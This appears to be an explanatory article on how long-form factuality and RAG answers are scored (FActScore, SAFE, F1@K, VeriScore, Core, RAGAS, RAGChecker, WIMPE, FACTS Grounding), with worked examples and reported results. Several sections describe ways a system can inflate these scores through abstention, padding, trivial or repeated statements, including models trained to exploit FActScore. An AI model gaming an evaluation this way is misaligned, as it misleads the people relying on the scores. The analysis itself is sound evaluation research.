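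Leaving out abstentions raises the score of a system that declines hard questions. If each abstention had counted as zero, ChatGPT would have scored 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, about half the gap between their reported scores. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

The number of facts matters because systems with similar precision can give very different amounts of information. In a later comparison of 12 language models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B had almost equal scores, 39.7% and 38.9%. But Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts each and Vicuna's about 46, so Vicuna's had more than twice as many supported facts and also many more unsupported ones.

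### The length penalty

The definition in the paper has no correction for short answers, but the program that Min (2023) released with it does. It multiplies each answer's precision by a penalty that depends on the number of facts, n, and on a setting called γ (gamma), which is 10 unless the user changes it:

Penalty = 1 if n is greater than γ, otherwise e^(1 − γ/n)

At ten facts the penalty is e^0 = 1, so the score doesn't change. The penalty is 0.78 at eight facts, 0.37 at five, and almost zero at one. Min and colleagues explain that ten facts correspond to about two sentences, and that the penalty rarely changes the ranking of systems unless one of them always writes very short answers. The penalty would usually not apply to Alpaca, with its 17 facts.

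All four statements in Answer A to the houseplant question are supported, but its penalty is e^(1 − 10/4) = e^(−1.5) = 0.22, so its score drops from 1.0 to 0.22. Answer B has ten statements, so it avoids the penalty and its score stays at 0.7. The penalty counts all statements, whether or not they are supported. Adding six false statements to Answer A would therefore raise its score from 0.22 to 0.40, even though its precision would fall to 4/10, because the penalty would no longer apply.

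By default, the program gives the penalised score, while the figures in the paper have no penalty. Abstention detection is also off by default, and the general-purpose detector only looks for replies that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain the words "provide more". Two teams can therefore report different FActScores for the same answers because they used different settings.

### How far off the automatic version was

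In the automatic version of FActScore, InstructGPT splits the biography into facts without human correction. For each fact, a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model uses them to judge whether the fact is true or false. Min and colleagues recommended ChatGPT and one other checker for this step. The other checker combined a small LLaMA model with a test of how well the fact's wording fit the Wikipedia text, and it accepted a fact only if it passed both. The table compares the two checkers' scores with the human scores.

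| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA with passages and word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The FActScore paper's summary gives an error of less than 2% relative to human scores, but only with the better checker for each system (LLaMA for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT for Perplexity). With the other checker, the error was between 5 and 10 percentage points. A team scoring a new system has no human score to compare with, so it can't know which checker is more accurate. Both checkers did rank the three systems in the right order.

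A small error in the average can also hide many wrong labels, because facts the checker wrongly accepts cancel out facts it wrongly rejects. Random guessing would give InstructGPT a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points too high. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at picking out unsupported facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected, which raised the estimated score. In a sample of 30 of its errors, 70% occurred because the passages contained no direct evidence either way.

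### SAFE: checking against the web

Wikipedia is incomplete, even for biographies. Min and colleagues took 30 facts about little-known people that ChatGPT had stated and annotators had marked as unsupported, searched the rest of the web, and found that three were correct. For other subjects there may be no single page to check against. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists the steps that follow once a model has split the answer:

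1. **Make each fact self-contained.** A language model replaces pronouns and other vague references with names.
2. **Judge relevance.** The model removes facts that have no bearing on the question.
3. **Write search queries.** The model turns the fact into a query for Google.
4. **Search.** The program collects the results.
5. **Decide.** The model judges whether the results support the fact.

If the grader used the web as the reference text, it would probably mark Answer B's remark about roots growing out of the pot as supported, which would raise the answer's precision from 0.7 to 0.8. The remark about clay pots would still be unsupported, because gardening sites contradict it.

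The extra steps are slow. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that 100 statements take 35 minutes with GPT-4 when the program handles them one by one. They also found that the relevance check sometimes removed facts it should have kept. They further object that Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human annotators only on the biographies from FActScore, the kind of text its splitting method was designed for, so the result is weak evidence that SAFE works on other kinds of answers. When Song and colleagues had people judge SAFE's lists of statements from a wider range of texts, the results were poor, as described below.

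### F1@K

SAFE comes with a new way to correct for short answers. It assumes that a reader wants a certain number of supported facts, K, and measures how close the answer gets to it. With S for the number of supported facts and N for the number of all facts, precision is S ÷ N, and the score is:

Recall up to K = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

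Supported facts beyond K don't raise an answer's recall, though they can still raise its precision. Unlike FActScore's length penalty, recall counts only supported facts, so adding false statements doesn't raise it.

All four of Answer A's statements are supported, so its precision is 1. If K is 4, its recall is 4/4 = 1 and its F1@K is 1. If K is 10, its recall is 4/10 = 0.4 and its F1@K is 2 × 1 × 0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 0.57. The table compares both answers, again using the leaflet as the reference text.

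| | Precision | Precision with length penalty | F1@K, K = 4 | F1@K, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

Answer A scores higher when K is 5 or less, and Answer B when K is 6 or more. The question about repotting gives no basis for choosing K.

A high K also encourages long answers. For an answer with no more than K supported statements, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K). If K is 10 and Answer A gains one supported statement and two unsupported ones, its score still rises, from 8/14 = 0.57 to 10/17 = 0.59.

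Researchers usually take K from the answers they are testing. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of facts in all the models' answers to questions of the same kind. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported facts, which gives a lower target whenever some facts fail the check. With either method, adding a few models that write long answers can raise K and lower the scores of models whose answers haven't changed. F1@K is still common. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a method for correcting long answers, also defines it.

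### How the split changes the score

FActScore and SAFE give every statement equal weight, so the score depends on how many statements the grader splits a sentence into. FActScore's splitting instructions include an example sentence which says that NASA selected Michael Collins in 1963 with its third group of astronauts. The sample answer splits this fact into five overlapping statements. The first is that Collins became an astronaut, and each later statement repeats the one before and adds a detail, ending with the year. An answer that got only the year wrong would score 4/5 for this part, but 0/1 if the grader kept the event as one statement.

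SAFE uses the same instructions and splits sentences in the same way. In an example from Song and colleagues, it splits one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on St Helena, into four statements: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An answer therefore gets most of the credit for what is really one claim before the grader reaches the part that is hard to check.

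VeriScore is designed to extract statements that each describe a single event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is kept as one statement. The drawback is that one wrong detail makes the entire statement unsupported. The model that extracts the statements is also given up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after it, so it can replace pronouns during extraction, without SAFE's separate revision step.

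The effect of the split on scores varies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, graded biographies written by the small model Mistral 7B twice, first with FActScore's instructions and then with instructions that produce finer splits. The average scores were 54.0% and 53.9%, but for a version of the model trained to write uninformative biographies, they were 83.0% and 75.9%.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) made a bigger change by replacing both of FActScore's closed models with open ones, using Olmo to split answers into facts and Gemma to check them. The ten systems it graded ranked in the same order as with the ChatGPT checker, but every score fell, by 8 to 25 points. GPT-4 went from 73.1% to 50.1%. When Gemma checked facts that people had already corrected, its scores were within about 6 points of the human scores, so Olmo's splitting may account for much of the drop,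 although Lage and Ostermann didn't test the two changes separately. Changing the splitter seems to affect rankings less than scores, and FActScores produced with different sets of models are not comparable.

Splitting an answer into statements also loses the connections between them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football coach. Each fact is true of one of them, so Wikipedia supports every statement and the paragraph can score 100%, even though it doesn't accurately describe either man. Finer splitting can't fix this, because the error is in how the facts are combined.

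### Trivial and repeated facts

A system can also raise its precision by stating the obvious. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times is entirely accurate. When they asked ChatGPT to state an obviously true fact about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words, it wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league.

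The corrections for short answers don't prevent repetition from inflating a score, and may even encourage it. If Answer A made each of its four statements three times, a grader that didn't remove duplicates would count 12 supported statements out of 12. The length penalty would no longer apply, and F1@K would be 1.0 at K = 10, even though the repetition added no information.

Core, the repair that Jiang and colleagues propose, is a filter that runs between splitting and checking. It first gives each statement a weight for how informative it is:

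Weight = −log(probability that the statement is true, given only trivial facts)

For biographies, the trivial facts are claims such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes", and a trained model estimates the probability of each statement given those facts. A statement with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 5% has a weight of 3.0. Core then selects the set of statements with the highest total weight in which no statement follows from another. It also drops statements that follow from the trivial facts. Only the selected statements are fact-checked, and the score is their precision.

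To test the Core filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 to write bad biographies, some full of trivial facts and others full of repetition. They then scored the biographies using FActScore with and without the filter.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
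| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2's biographies get a much higher FActScore than those of an ordinary Mistral 7B, but they score almost zero with Core. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher with Core.

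The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. On healthcare questions, which the researchers graded with SAFE, Core cut the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of that drop may be a fair deduction for stating the obvious, but Core relies on other models to judge which statements are obvious or repeated, and those models make mistakes. The bad biographies came from models that the researchers had trained to write them, so the experiment shows that a system could exploit FActScore, not that ordinary systems do. The risk is greatest when developers train a system to raise such a score. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated one such method on a reduced budget and found only a small gain in precision, along with less detail.

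### Statements that cannot be checked

Nearly every sentence in a biography contains a fact, but other kinds of answers also include advice, opinions, jokes and comparisons. FActScore and SAFE tend to extract these too, and because no source supports them, they lower the precision of an answer that contains no errors. Song and colleagues found statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" in SAFE's lists. They also found checkable but pointless statements, such as "3.2 is a number".

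VeriScore instructs its model to extract only verifiable statements. It finds an average of 2.31 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 in biographies, 0.92 in general chatbot conversations and 0.03 in short stories. Three people compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and chose the one with more checkable and less uncheckable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and they preferred VeriScore's more often for biographies too. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because it left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of the worst statements.

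Even a verifiable statement may be impossible to settle with a web search. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 statements with the search results for each:

| Verdict | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 42% |

Most of the inconclusive statements had a part that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted, for example because the statement referred to "a systematic review" without specifying which one. Because so few statements were contradicted, VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive statements as "unsupported". A low VeriScore may therefore mean that an answer is wrong, vague, or about a topic on which Google finds little.

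*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERIFY, a method for grading answers to everyday chatbot requests that has a separate label for statements it cannot judge. A language model first divides the answer into units and labels each by type, such as fact, claim, instruction, question or disclaimer. Only facts and claims are checked, where a "claim" is a statement that may be subjective or depend on context. The grader then uses evidence from the web to label each one as supported, unsupported or undecidable, so a reader can at least see how much of the answer it was unable to judge. *FactBench* reports that VERIFY's judgments correlate more strongly with human ones than those of earlier methods do.

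### Which facts are missing

F1@K measures coverage by counting supported facts, regardless of which facts they are. An answer about repotting could reach K = 10 with ten correct statements about the history of compost, just as it could with ten useful instructions, unless the relevance check removed them. Jafari and colleagues argue that you can't tell from the models' own answers how many facts a good answer needs, since that depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants.

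Their alternative, importance-aware recall, returns to a list of key points. A program builds the list from retrieved documents and weights each point by relevance and centrality. In April 2026 they published results for six models on the 183 biographies from FActScore, 200 questions from LongFact (which covers 38 topics), and 200 requests from LongForm (prompts generated from existing documents). The table shows the range across the models when every key point counts equally.

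| Questions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm | 20–33% | 4–9% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on coverage. Their results show this clearly for LongForm and by a smaller margin for biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher coverage than precision. The scores themselves also look too low. GPT-4o mini's precision on biographies was 13%, whereas human annotators had given the older ChatGPT 58% for the same people. The most likely explanation is that the retrieved documents contained too little of what the models wrote. Comparing the two percentages directly is risky in any case, because a longer list of key points lowers coverage even if the answer stays the same.

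Making more statements did little to increase coverage of the key points. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight statements for every key point on the list and covered 44% of the points with a precision of 29%. GPT-4o mini made about five statements per key point and covered 43% with a precision of 39%. Under F1@K, many of Gemini's additional statements could have counted as coverage if a source supported them, whether or not they matched a key point on the list.

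The researchers also shortened the list to the five most important points and then to one, and the results depended on how the program ranked the points. Models covered the single top fact less often when the program chose it only by relevance to the question than when it also considered how central the fact was to the topic. A model writing about a scientist, for instance, might reliably mention the discovery that made her famous but leave out a less famous fact that the user had asked about. For the full list, relevance was more useful than centrality.

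### Precision or coverage in current models

Recent evidence suggests that omissions are still a serious weakness of leading models, but it doesn't show that they are always a bigger problem than unsupported statements. Jafari and colleagues tested only older or smaller models. Among the leading models in Santillana's Formula 1 test, Grok 4.3 was much weaker on coverage than on precision in Portuguese, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on coverage.

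The largest recent test of coverage is GAMUT, a Meta benchmark described in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to make it. For each question, models and human annotators listed key points in critical, valuable and background tiers. The list can also include requirements that separate facts can't express, such as naming at least two dishes from a longer list or giving steps in the right order.

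A grader decides whether the answer meets each point, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a tier is:

Tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missed + 2 × contradicted)

The three tiers then count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. Of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 58.7%. This is not the percentage of points it covered, because the score includes half marks and deductions. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to draft the questions and key points, and these could reflect what it tends to include in an answer. Some of the difficulty is in recognising the object in the picture. Scores were higher on a text-only version, but the increase was about the same for every model. Chen and colleagues conclude that completeness is far from solved.

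For the houseplant question, the leaflet's five essential points can serve as the critical tier and its three useful points as the valuable tier. With no background points, these tiers have weights of two thirds and one third. Answer A meets four of the five critical points and none of the valuable ones, so it scores 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53. Answer B meets all the critical points. It also meets two valuable points but contradicts the third, so it scores (2 − 2) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0 in that tier and 0.67 in total. Its bad advice about feeding cancels the credit for two good tips. The false remark about clay pots doesn't lower its score, because GAMUT checks only the points on the list. GAMUT therefore measures omissions and some errors, but not the precision of the rest of the answer.

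## RAGAS and RAGChecker: scoring against a written reference answer

FActScore and SAFE have no list of what an answer should contain, and GAMUT checks only the items on its list. With a written reference answer, a grader can measure both precision, by looking for the answer's statements in the reference, and coverage, by looking for the reference's statements in the answer. RAGAS and RAGChecker, two widely cited tools that work this way, are designed for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the task of TREC's RAG track. In a RAG system, the retriever finds passages and the generator, a language model, writes an answer from them.

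### Shared, added and missing statements

RAGAS is an open-source library of scores, and the one that needs a reference answer has the name "answer correctness". Ragas' *Answer Correctness* gives the example of the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". A language model sorts the statements in the two texts into three groups:

- **True positives (TP)** appear in both texts: Einstein was born in 1879.
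- **False positives (FP)** appear only in the answer: Einstein was born in Spain.
- **False negatives (FN)** appear only in the reference: Einstein was born in Germany.

The factual part of the score is:

Factual score = TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

Here that gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5. The formula is F1 written in terms of counts.

The wrong birthplace counts as two errors, because "Spain" is a false positive and the missing "Germany" is a false negative. An answer that gave only the year would have scored 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. A statement about something that isn't in the reference counts as only one error, whether it is true or false.

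With the leaflet as the reference answer, Answer A to the houseplant question has four shared statements, none added and four missing, so its factual score is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Answer B has seven shared, three added and one missing, which gives 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78.

RAGAS then mixes the factual score with a measure of text similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program calculates how close the two lists are. Ragas' *Metrics*, the library's technical reference, lists default weights of 0.75 and 0.25:

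Answer correctness = 0.75 × factual score + 0.25 × text similarity

Users can change both weights, as well as the β of the factual part, which is 1 by default.

The similarity part may not help. In one of the library's examples, the answer and the reference give the same date for the first Super Bowl and differ only in "Jan" and "January", yet the score is 0.95. If the factual score was 1, as it should have been, the default weights imply a similarity of 0.8. Similarity can also raise the score of an answer that contains a factual error. The sentences about Spain and Germany are nearly the same apart from one word, so their similarity is probably high. If it were 0.9, the answer's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

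### Faithfulness to the retrieved passages

RAGAS also has a faithfulness score, which is easy to confuse with answer correctness. It doesn't use a reference answer at all:

Faithfulness = statements supported by the retrieved passages ÷ all statements in the answer

In the example from Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the retrieved passage describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that gives his birthplace as Germany and his birth date as 20 March scores 0.5, because the passage supports only the first of its two statements.

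If the retriever finds a page with a mistake and the model repeats the mistake, the answer scores high on faithfulness but low on correctness. The scores are reversed if the retriever finds nothing useful and the model answers correctly anyway. According to Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, this second pattern indicates that the model is relying on its training data.

Faithfulness is the older of the two scores. Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Ragas*, along with a score for how well the answer addresses the question and another for how much irrelevant material the retriever brought back. They wanted scores that work without a reference answer because developers of RAG systems often don't have one.

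The faithfulness test used 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, too recent for ChatGPT to have learned about in training. ChatGPT answered one question per page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and two people judged which answer was more faithful to the page. RAGAS picked the same answer as the people 95% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10 matched their choice 72% of the time.

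The test was easy, though, because one answer in each pair was written with the source and the other without it. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and found that ROUGE-L, which only compares words, picked the right answer 90% of the time. RAGAS with GPT-4o picked it 94% of the time, counting ties as half, which is a difference of two questions out of 50. Neither result shows how well RAGAS would catch one wrong date in an otherwise faithful answer.

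### RAGChecker: tracing errors to the retriever or the generator

A developer can't tell from a low correctness score alone what to fix, so *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares the answer, the reference answer and the retrieved passages.

RAGAS and RAGChecker both use a language model to split the answer and the reference into statements. To measure precision, a checker tests whether each statement in the answer follows from the reference. To measure coverage, it tests whether each statement in the reference follows from the answer. The overall score is the F1 of precision and coverage.

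The direction matters because one statement often supports another without being supported by it. If the reference contains the single statement "use a pot one size larger with drainage holes" and the answer says only "use a pot one size larger", the reference supports the answer's statement, but the answer doesn't support the reference's because it leaves out the drainage holes. RAGChecker can record both results, while RAGAS has to classify the two statements as shared or not.

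Next, RAGChecker looks for the answer's statements in the retrieved passages. It treats a passage as relevant if the passage supports at least one statement in the reference answer. For the houseplant question, the retriever might return two passages. One is a gardening guide with most of the leaflet's advice and the remark about roots growing out of the pot, but nothing about watering the day before. The other is a fertiliser advertisement that recommends feeding at once. Answer B's statements would then fall into all five of RAGChecker's groups. The last column gives the average share of statements in each group for the best system Ru and colleagues tested, GPT-4 with the E5-Mistral retriever.

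| In the reference answer? | In the passages? | RAGChecker's term | Example from Answer B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | Repot in spring | 60.6% |
| Yes | No | Self-knowledge | Water the day before | 1.4% |
| No | In a relevant passage | Relevant noise sensitivity | Roots growing out of the pot | 28.9% |
| No | In an irrelevant passage | Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Start feeding the same week | 3.5% |
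| No | No | Hallucination | Clay pots keep compost moist | 5.7% |

Statements in the "self-knowledge" group are correct but come from the model's own memory. Ru and colleagues treat a lower share of these statements as better because they assume a RAG system should rely on its documents. Irrelevant noise points to a problem with the retriever, which supplied a passage it shouldn't have, and hallucination points to a problem with the generator. Relevant noise is harder to attribute to either, since the retriever found a useful passage but the model drew an incorrect statement from it.

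RAGChecker counts any statement that doesn't follow from the reference answer as incorrect, and Ru and colleagues assume that their reference answers are complete. The remark about roots is good advice, but it counts as noise because the leaflet doesn't mention it. In the table, about three quarters of the "incorrect" statements came from relevant passages. Some were surely misleading or beside the point, but others could have been true details that the reference answer left out, and RAGChecker can't distinguish between them.

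RAGChecker can also separate the retriever's omissions from the generator's. In the same system, the retrieved passages contained 83.5% of the reference's statements, so the retriever missed 16.5%. GPT-4, the generator, used 60.4% of the statements the retriever found, so it left out roughly twice as many as the retriever missed. These models are long out of date, but the method is just as useful for current ones.

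Fixing one fault can make another look worse. Replacing an older keyword search with E5-Mistral raised the share of reference statements found in the passages from 74.0% to 83.5%, and GPT-4's hallucinations fell from 8.7% to 5.7% of its statements. But relevant noise rose from 26.2% to 28.9%. Instructing models to use the passages more fully and ignore noise increased their use of relevant material, but also increased their noise. If some of that "noise" is true detail, the trade-off is smaller than it looks.

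### Comparison with human judgments

Ru and colleagues had two annotators judge each of 280 pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair coming from two of their RAG systems. The annotators compared the answers for correctness, completeness and overall quality on a five-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers then calculated the correlation between these judgments and the difference in each automatic score between the two answers.

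| | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| RAGAS, text similarity only | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| The two annotators with each other | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

RAGChecker came closest to the annotators on all three when the comparison used the sizes of the differences. When it used rankings instead, RAGAS did slightly better on completeness, 0.61 against 0.58. The RAGAS figures are for text similarity alone, which correlated best with the human judgments among the RAGAS scores tested, so they don't show how well the default mixture of facts and similarity works.

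Stronger graders made little difference to how closely correctness scores matched people's judgments. Li and colleagues ran RAGChecker on the same 280 pairs with three newer models and got correlations between 0.46 and 0.50, the highest with GPT-4o. Their own grader, a model with only 7 billion parameters that they trained to split, check and score answers in one pass, also reached 0.50. Gaps of a few hundredths mean little here, since the two teams got different correlations for ROUGE-L on the same pairs, 0.32 and 0.40, presumably because they set it up differently. All the graders in both papers are old by 2026 standards, so current ones may come closer to the 0.64 correlation between people.

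### Weighted points and a separate conflict mark

RAGAS and RAGChecker give every statement in the reference answer the same weight. Weighted Importance Multi-Point Evaluation (WIMPE), which Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, published in April 2026, borrows from the way teachers mark exams. GPT-4o turns the reference answer into "scoring points" and gives each a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). It then marks how well the answer covers each point, with 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. Separately, it gives the point a conflict mark of 1 if the answer contradicts it and 0 if not. There are two results:

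Coverage score = sum of (coverage mark × weight) ÷ sum of the weights

Conflict score = sum of (conflict mark × weight) ÷ sum of the weights

If the leaflet's five essential points each have a weight of 3 and its three useful points each have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 18. Answer A has a coverage score of 12/18 = 0.67 and a conflict score of 0. Answer B has a coverage score of 17/18 = 0.94 and a conflict score of 1/18 = 0.06, for its advice about feeding. Yu and colleagues call the conflict score a "penalty" but don't subtract it from the coverage score, so contradicting a point lowers coverage by the same amount as omitting it. The remark about clay pots affects neither score because it doesn't contradict anything in the leaflet.

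The paper's summary reports higher correlations "with human annotations", but the rankings in its main experiment came from GPT-4o. For each of 702 questions, GPT-4o ranked answers from ten models, and the researchers kept sets of three answers that were far apart in the ranking. Two PhD students checked a sample of these rankings and agreed with more than 85% of them. This check supports the rankings but doesn't directly test WIMPE against human scores. GPT-4o also wrote the scoring points and marked the answers, so some of the agreement between WIMPE and the rankings may come from using the same model for both.

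With that caveat, on nine of the ten datasets the coverage score matched the rankings better than three other methods that used a language model as the grader. Its average correlation with the rankings on each dataset ranged from 0.34 for questions about several documents to 0.88 for questions about stories. The exception was the contracts dataset, where an overall rating on a five-level scale had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the coverage score. The conflict score usually matched the rankings less well than the coverage score did.

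The importance weights contributed surprisingly little. Yu and colleagues tried three changes to the coverage score on three of the datasets:

| | Financial questions | Meeting summaries | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 0.545 | 0.582 | 0.338 |
| Equal weights | 0.540 | 0.592 | 0.333 |
| Random weights | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.328 |
| Partial coverage counted as full | 0.482 | 0.554 | 0.249 |

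They describe the drops as noticeable and conclude that the weights are necessary. The results don't clearly support this, since equal weights did slightly better on meeting summaries and even random weights caused a drop of at most 0.036. Distinguishing partial from full coverage mattered more on two of the three datasets. Weights might help more with closely matched answers, which the experiment deliberately left out.

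### A scale from −2 to +2

Other graders put coverage and conflict on a single scale. One published set of grading instructions, for comparing a text with a reference checklist, has five marks for each point:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | The text states the point fully and accurately |
| +1 | The text mentions it incompletely or ambiguously |
| 0 | The text omits it |
| −1 | The text makes a different claim that doesn't strictly contradict it |
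| −2 | The text contradicts it |

The final score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The leaflet's eight points allow a maximum of 16, so Answer A gets 8/16 = 50%. Answer B gets 14 for the seven points it covers and loses 2 for the feeding advice, so it gets 12/16 = 75%. If it had left out feeding altogether, it would have scored 14/16 = 87.5%.

On this scale, a contradiction is therefore worse than an omission and cancels the credit for one fully covered point. WIMPE scores the two separately, so its users must decide how much a conflict matters. The checklist has no importance weights, so a contradiction about the pot's drainage holes would lower the score as much as one about when to start feeding.

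The instructions also specify two counts that preserve some of the lost detail. A "safety score" counts the points marked −1 or −2, and a "comprehensiveness score" counts those marked 0. Lower is better for both, despite their names. Answer A has a safety score of 0 and a comprehensiveness score of 4, while Answer B has 1 and 0.

The mark of −1 is the most debatable part of the scale. A claim that differs from the one on the checklist might be a good alternative, but it scores lower than saying nothing on the point and counts as a safety problem.

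### When the reference answer is incomplete

A good answer can lose points in a similar way under RAGAS. Take the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" again, and an answer that gives both facts and adds that he was born in the city of Ulm, which is true. It has two shared statements, one added and none missing:

Factual score = 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

Without the extra detail, it would have scored 1.0. An answer that wrongly named Munich would also score 0.8. With a second true detail, such as his birthday, the score would fall to 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, the same as for an answer that gave the year but not the country.

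The blog post *What are couple of issues with RAGAS?* (2025) lists differences in detail between the generated and reference answers as a recurring problem, along with heavy deductions for small omissions in short answers, but this is only an informal impression from looking over scores. Yu and colleagues give a clearer example from summaries of hotel reviews. Their reference summaries described the majority opinion and tended to leave out the few guests who disagreed. Some models included those guests' views, and the analysis counted the resulting mixed summaries as errors, although a traveller might well prefer them.

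A longer reference answer is one remedy. Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the short reference answers in six of their ten subject areas, so that a model's detailed answer would have more to match. But GPT-4 was also one of the models they tested, and it may have had an advantage if it tends to choose the same details each time.

Another option is to give additions less weight. RAGAS has a separate "factual correctness" score that can report precision, coverage or F1. In coverage mode, the answer with Ulm gets 1.0. Raising β from 1 to 2 in the F-score formula gives it 0.91. But both methods give the answer with Munich the same score as the one with Ulm. WIMPE's conflict mark doesn't distinguish them either, because Munich is in Germany and so contradicts neither scoring point.

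A grader needs a second source to tell the Ulm statement from the Munich one, and RAGChecker already has one in the retrieved passages. If a passage supports only the Ulm statement, only that statement counts towards faithfulness, although both still lower the F1 score. A developer who sees low precision with high faithfulness should therefore read some of the added statements before blaming the model, since the reference answer may be incomplete.

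## FACTS Grounding: one unsupported statement fails the whole answer

An answer with 19 supported statements and one invented one gets 0.95 on RAGAS's faithfulness score but fails under FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google. The benchmark has 1,719 tasks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024). Of these, 860 are public and 859 are private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

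Each task consists of a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read), or about 20,000 words, but the average is 2,500 tokens. One document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and how they will affect the people who do the job now. Another covers federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" About half of the tasks are in medicine and law, and the rest are in technology, finance and retail.

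Hired writers produced the requests, as Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. The team then removed any that called for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a failure should mostly mean that the model didn't keep to the document. The documents come from the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the requests are new and the model has to follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere.

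### The eligibility stage

When one unsupported statement fails an answer, every extra statement is another chance to fail, so the easiest way to score well would be to write very little. Suppose 99% of a model's statements are supported and its errors are independent. An answer with ten statements would then pass 90% of the time, but one with 50 statements would pass only 61% of the time.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that sentence, so it would pass a check for unsupported statements, even though it doesn't give any reasons.

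The first stage is meant to catch such answers. A language model acting as a grader, which the benchmark calls a "judge", compares the answer with the request and with a "baseline" answer. It lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, ranks them by importance and checks whether the answer follows each one. Its verdict is "no issues", "minor issues" or "major issues". Answers ruled ineligible count as failures, even if they are accurate. In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges found major issues.

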